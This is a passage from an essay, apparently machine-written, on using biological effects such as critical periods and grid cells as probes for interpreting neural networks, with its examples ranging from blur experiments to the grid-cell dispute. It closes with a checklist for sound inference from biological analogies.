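2. Biologists attribute this to chemical changes that open and close a window of plasticity.
3. Artificial networks have no such chemistry.
4. Networks also suffer lasting harm from an early deficit and little from a late one.
5. A critical period can therefore occur without the chemistry.
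6. Something common to learning systems probably produces it in both animals and networks.

The conclusion that a critical period can occur without the chemistry is sound, because networks trained at a fixed learning rate have one even though nothing outside them reduces their plasticity over time. This assumes that "critical period" means the same thing in networks and animals. Both qualify if the term refers to damage that ordinary later experience doesn't repair. If the damage must be impossible to repair, the networks mostly fail the definition, because a higher learning rate removes most of the loss, but the cats and mice that recovered after an injection in the good eye fail it too.

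The chemistry involved in an effect may be necessary in animals even though it isn't necessary in every system that learns. For example, closing one eye has no effect on ocular dominance in mice with a disrupted gene for making GABA, and no experiment on an artificial network can change that.

The inference from a shared effect to a shared cause is weak. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a paper on what language models can tell us about people, compares birds with aeroplanes and uses the term *multiple realizability* for cases in which different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Such cases are a particular problem when both systems are black boxes, because researchers can't simply compare their mechanisms.

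Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent, in many claims about brains that are based on a network's behaviour. Researchers reason that if a network works like a brain, it should behave like one. They then observe that it does and conclude that it works like a brain. Conclusions in artificial neuroscience are mostly about networks rather than brains, but inferring a shared cause from a shared effect is the same mistake.

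A match can still count as evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the match would be if the causes were different:

$$\frac{P(\text{same cause}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{same cause})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same cause})}{P(\text{different})}$$

An unexpected contrast is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a similar curve, as some invented percentages can show. Suppose a hump-shaped sensitivity curve would appear 90% of the time if the cause were the same and 60% of the time if it were different. Finding the hump then multiplies the odds of a shared cause by 1.5, which raises an initial probability of 50% to 60%. Suppose also that upside-down pictures would prove harmless 90% of the time under a shared cause and 20% of the time otherwise. Finding that they are harmless multiplies the odds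 by 4.5, which raises the same initial 50% to 82%.

The answer may also involve both chemistry and information processing. Achille and colleagues suggest that the brain's mechanisms for rewiring may have evolved under pressure from basic facts about information processing. Chemistry would then be the immediate cause of a kitten's critical period, and those facts would explain why the chemistry evolved. Experiments on networks can make this idea more plausible but can't test it, because it concerns the history of animals.

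The common factor must be more specific than learning, since language models can learn a second language without showing a critical period for it.

### Explaining training and explaining a decision

Achille and colleagues present their work partly as a contribution to "explainable" AI, a term that covers several different tasks. Thompson (2021) points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that an explanation concerns a particular phenomenon, such as why a pendulum swings, rather than a whole object or system. "Explaining the brain" is shorthand for explaining all the phenomena that involve the brain, and the same is true of explaining a network.

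Blur experiments help explain why a network does worse after 60 epochs of blurred pictures, but they barely help explain why it mistook one particular cat for a dog. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, gives the more consequential example of explaining why a system refused one person a loan but not another. Knowing how the system's early training affected its average accuracy would be little help to the person it refused.

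A network's training history can help explain a single mistake. An experimenter could train 20 networks on images that are blurred early in training and 20 on images that are never blurred, then test them all on the same picture. If 18 of the networks trained with blur and only 3 of the others got it wrong, the blur would probably be part of the reason. But this comparison wouldn't show which features led a network to its answer.

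The findings are more useful to people who design training. Engineers commonly train a network on one task before another because this usually helps, but Achille and colleagues warn that it can hurt, even when both tasks use the same labels and the first pictures are only slightly blurred. This warning is a prediction about a network's behaviour, which is one of the things they wanted from explainable AI.

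Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, distinguish two further goals. In AI, the goal of interpreting a network is to find out how its parts contribute to its output, while in neuroscience it is to match those parts to things that neuroscientists study, such as brain areas or feedback connections. They argue that researchers can pursue either goal without the other. Artificial neuroscience mainly pursues the AI goal. For example, the resemblance between the Fisher information curve and the density of synapses in a macaque's brain may interest neuroscientists, but it doesn't help explain the network.

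A familiar biological name can also make an effect seem better explained than it is. Thompson quotes the philosopher Craver's remark that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Critics of using networks as brain models complain that this replaces one black box with another, and borrowing from biology to explain networks carries a similar risk. For example, biologists still disagree about when the kitten's critical period begins and whether ocular dominance is a good measure of it.

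### What the probe adds to a direct study of training

Researchers can also study training without any biology. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe *developmental interpretability*, which tries to work out what a network computes from how it changes during training, often using singular learning theory. Studying training directly has led to some closely related findings. Ash and Adams discovered the harm from warm starting because engineers wanted to save computing time, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found the early rise in Fisher information by varying the learning rate.

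The biological probe mainly led to experiments that few people would otherwise have thought of. Achille and colleagues say that earlier theory had concentrated on the end of training and neglected the beginning. Watching an undisturbed network more closely wouldn't have revealed its sensitivity to blur. Research on animals also suggested comparing noise with blur, because some kittens grow up in the dark, and mismatched halves with one blurred half, because some children have a squint rather than a cataract.

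The explanations then came from ordinary analysis. The pathway equations show why a head start lasts, and the learning-rate experiments show how much of the damage later training can undo. Neither explanation depends on findings from kittens. The biology helped researchers find the effect, but it doesn't make any explanation of the effect more likely to be true.

Using biological effects as probes also limits what researchers look for, because they can borrow only effects that biologists have already described. A network may have important problems with no known counterpart in animals. One possible example is that heavily pre-trained language models can lose general abilities, whereas people who spend more of their childhood with a language find it harder to lose.

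### The dispute over grid cells

Sometimes an effect appears in a network because researchers effectively built it in. *Grid cells* are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. Each one fires at many places in a room, arranged in a regular triangular pattern. The cells belong to groups called *modules*, within which the patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

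Many neuroscientists believe that grid cells serve *path integration*, keeping track of your position from your own movements. In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained to navigate developed similar units. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found grid-like patterns, though many were square. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If that claim were true, it would suggest that the task explains why brains have grid cells.

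Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test the claim. Each received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, and had to report its position. Most learned to do so to within 10 cm, but few developed even one grid-like unit.

Whether grids formed depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates formed no grids. Other networks had outputs that imitated *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire in one or a few places. These networks formed no grids when each output was a bell-shaped bump of activity around its place, but they did when each output was a narrow bump minus a broader one, which leaves a ring of inhibition around the peak.

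This target already contains a preferred spacing. Any pattern in space is a sum of waves, and if the two bumps have the same total, the strength of the waves with frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

Here $\sigma_E$ is the width of the narrow bump and $\sigma_I$ the width of the broad one. A single bump has only the first term, which is largest at $k=0$, so no wavelength stands out. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the difference between the two terms is zero at $k=0$ and greatest at a wavelength of about 78 cm. Doubling both widths doubles this wavelength. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dependence in their networks, where the target's width determined the grid spacing.

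Whether grids formed also depended on the exact shape of the target. Several papers described the target as the difference between two bumps of equal height, but their code gave the bumps roughly equal totals. When the heights are equal, the broad bump outweighs the narrow one and $k=0$ dominates again. Networks trained on this target formed no grids.

Real place cells fire in areas of different sizes, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs these properties, the networks still tracked their position accurately, but the grids disappeared. Even networks with grids almost always had only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the earlier researchers built the known shape of grid cells into the target, and that such models would probably not have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them.

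### The reply and what survived

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defend the link between grid cells and path integration in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Their theory explains when hexagonal grids form and why it matters that firing rates can't be negative. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) report three replies from Sorscher's group: the theory already accounted for the failed networks, the grids still formed when the target's width changed, and simple bumps could also produce regular patterns with the right settings.

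Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the reply had tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, whereas grids often vanished between 8 and 20 cm. The new patterns from simple bumps were square and came from a different kind of network, which randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training. Reducing this *dropout* removed the patterns without making navigation worse. They also said they had always objected to the original papers crediting path integration with an effect that came from the target, not to fine-tuning as such. Sorscher and colleagues had obtained grids from the same targets in networks given no information about movement.

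Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, take a position between the two. They don't think the need for precise settings rules out the theory, because the brain could use those settings. A worse problem is that real place cells lack the ring of inhibition the theory needs. They also find that without path integration, the special target produces hexagonal patterns tilted by 30 degrees relative to one another, which experimenters don't see in animals. Adding path integration lines the patterns up, as in a real module.

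They then calculated the best code for position under different requirements, assuming a limited number of neurons that can't have negative activity:

| How the score rewards telling positions apart | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps rewarding extra separation between positions that are already distinct | place cells | one grid module |
| It stops once two positions are distinct enough | cells with several irregular firing places | several grid modules |

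When there were more neurons than positions, place cells were best in every case. This result is more informative than finding grids in one successful network, because it shows which requirements produce grids and which don't.

An *eLife* reviewer of the paper warned against using the same model both to discover what grid cells are for and to find settings that produce them, since researchers can adjust the settings until the cells appear. Dorrell and Whittington replied that a theory that works only with narrow settings can still be useful, but that researchers should vary the settings and say how the results limit their claims. They also agreed to tone down their description of the animal evidence for path integration.

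Even realistic grid cells in a network may do a different job from those in an animal performing the same task. Dorrell and Whittington report that some standard networks can track their position without their grid cells. They rely instead on units that respond to stripes of space and split two-dimensional movement into separate one-dimensional problems. In the leading model of the brain's circuit, grid cells are essential for tracking position.

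### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Another group had found that path-integrating networks could predict recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice could. This is surprising if the networks develop few grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the predictions succeed partly because the networks' activity varies in many independent ways, which gives a statistical fit more to work with. They measure this variety as

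$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_r\lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r\lambda_r^2}$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the variance of the activity along direction $r$. If four directions each have a variance of 25, $D$ is 4. If one has a variance of 97 and the other three have 1 each, $D$ is only about 1.06. Networks with a higher $D$ predicted the mouse recordings better, and other groups found similar relationships for vision in macaques and hearing in people. These are correlations, so they don't prove that variety is the reason for the good predictions.

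The same issue divides researchers who study vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) challenge the common view that deep networks are the best models of biological vision. This view rests largely on findings that deep networks are better than other models at classifying photographs and at predicting people's errors and brain signals. Bowers and colleagues object that a network can match human accuracy using a very different strategy, and that networks often fail to reproduce the results of psychological experiments on perception.

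The journal published their article with replies from other researchers. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, regard networks as a language for stating hypotheses about the brain. On this view, if one network fails, that counts against the hypothesis it expresses, not against the whole approach. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept the criticism and say that the mismatch with human strategies is growing as networks get larger and more accurate. They want better training data and learning algorithms. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep deep learning but use tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled movements.

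In their response, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want researchers to abandon networks. They object to the emphasis on predicting existing data and the tendency to play down failures, and they think models should aim at explanation. The published version, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), says that everyone in the debate expects networks to play an important part in vision research. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what models are for and how to judge their resemblance to people.

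Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Achille and colleagues, who don't offer their networks as models of human vision. Their method also has an advantage over a prediction score, because they change one condition and observe what happens. But if networks and people recognise objects by different features, blur may harm them for different reasons, even when the curves match.

### From an observation to a mechanism

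*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes principles for working out mechanisms in networks, based partly on mistakes neuroscientists have made. It begins with measurement, since any conclusion depends on how researchers obtained the data. For the blur experiments, this means checking whether Fisher information falls because the network depends less on its connections or because it has become more confident.

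Researchers should also treat their choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a circuit or a whole layer, as a hypothesis. They need to show that the network uses the information they find there. Experimenters can detect an object's category from activity in many visual areas of the human brain, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. When experimenters temporarily silence one song area in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song immediately becomes abnormal. If they destroy the area permanently, the song recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs other areas, so it doesn't isolate what the silenced area does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part is thought to do and predicting what an intervention should change, what it shouldn't, and when.

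How the parts work together also matters. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both sides of a motor area are active. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Each side can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could not have shown this. The last principle is to check what stays the same across networks and tasks, since different parts may carry out the same computation.

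Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a network as a hypothesis about the world outside it, which other evidence has to test. This view fits the critical-period work well. Competition between pathways explains certain results in linear networks and suggests experiments on animals, but only those experiments can show whether the same kind of competition happens in a brain.

He and colleagues recommend saying which level a claim applies to. They use three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry when a sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it might use gears or a silicon chip.

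Two cash registers that both add correctly could use different algorithms. If both took longer on sums with more carrying, that would suggest a shared algorithm, but it wouldn't show whether either was built from gears or chips. A critical period is a pattern in what a system can learn, so finding one in both animals and networks is a match at the highest level. The contrast between blur and upside-down pictures gives some evidence about the algorithm, and nobody expects the implementations to match.

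Findings at different levels should also constrain one another. He and colleagues use deception by AI systems as an example. Researchers have mostly looked for the circuits responsible, but they also need to define deception in a network and establish when it occurs, or they won't know what the circuits are supposed to explain. A well-described biological effect can help because it comes with a definition and the conditions under which it occurs.

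*Trading places* adds a practical reason to study such broad effects. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons can be silenced or left active in 1,024 combinations, and 100 neurons in about $10^{30}$. An experimenter can establish that a network has a critical period without testing any of these combinations, but this result doesn't show how the circuit works.

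The essay also shows how to separate causes from mere predictors. The drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's disease and can cause headaches, so a headache might predict that a patient will improve. But treating the headache wouldn't affect the improvement. Fisher information peaks at about the same time as sensitivity to blur, but it could likewise predict the harm without causing it. Researchers could test this by using a penalty to keep Fisher information low while the pictures are blurred, then checking whether the final harm shrinks. Jastrzębski and colleagues used such a penalty, but not in networks trained on blurred pictures.

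### Tests for a biological probe

There are already checklists for related comparisons, such as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020). The problems with grid cells and the proposals for sounder inference suggest six tests for a biological effect used as a probe:

1. Researchers decide in advance which conditions and measurements in the network correspond to those in the animal, and which results would count as a mismatch.
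2. The effect survives reasonable changes in the design. Researchers report how often it appears, and check that the training target or an added penalty doesn't produce it directly.
3. The effect is absent where the biology predicts that it should be. A network harmed equally by every change in its training pictures would fail this test.
4. Changing the proposed cause changes the effect as predicted, including under conditions that didn't suggest the explanation in the first place.
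5. The explanation works without the analogy. Someone who knows nothing about kittens could state it and test it on a network.
6. Any conclusion about animals has support from experiments on animals.
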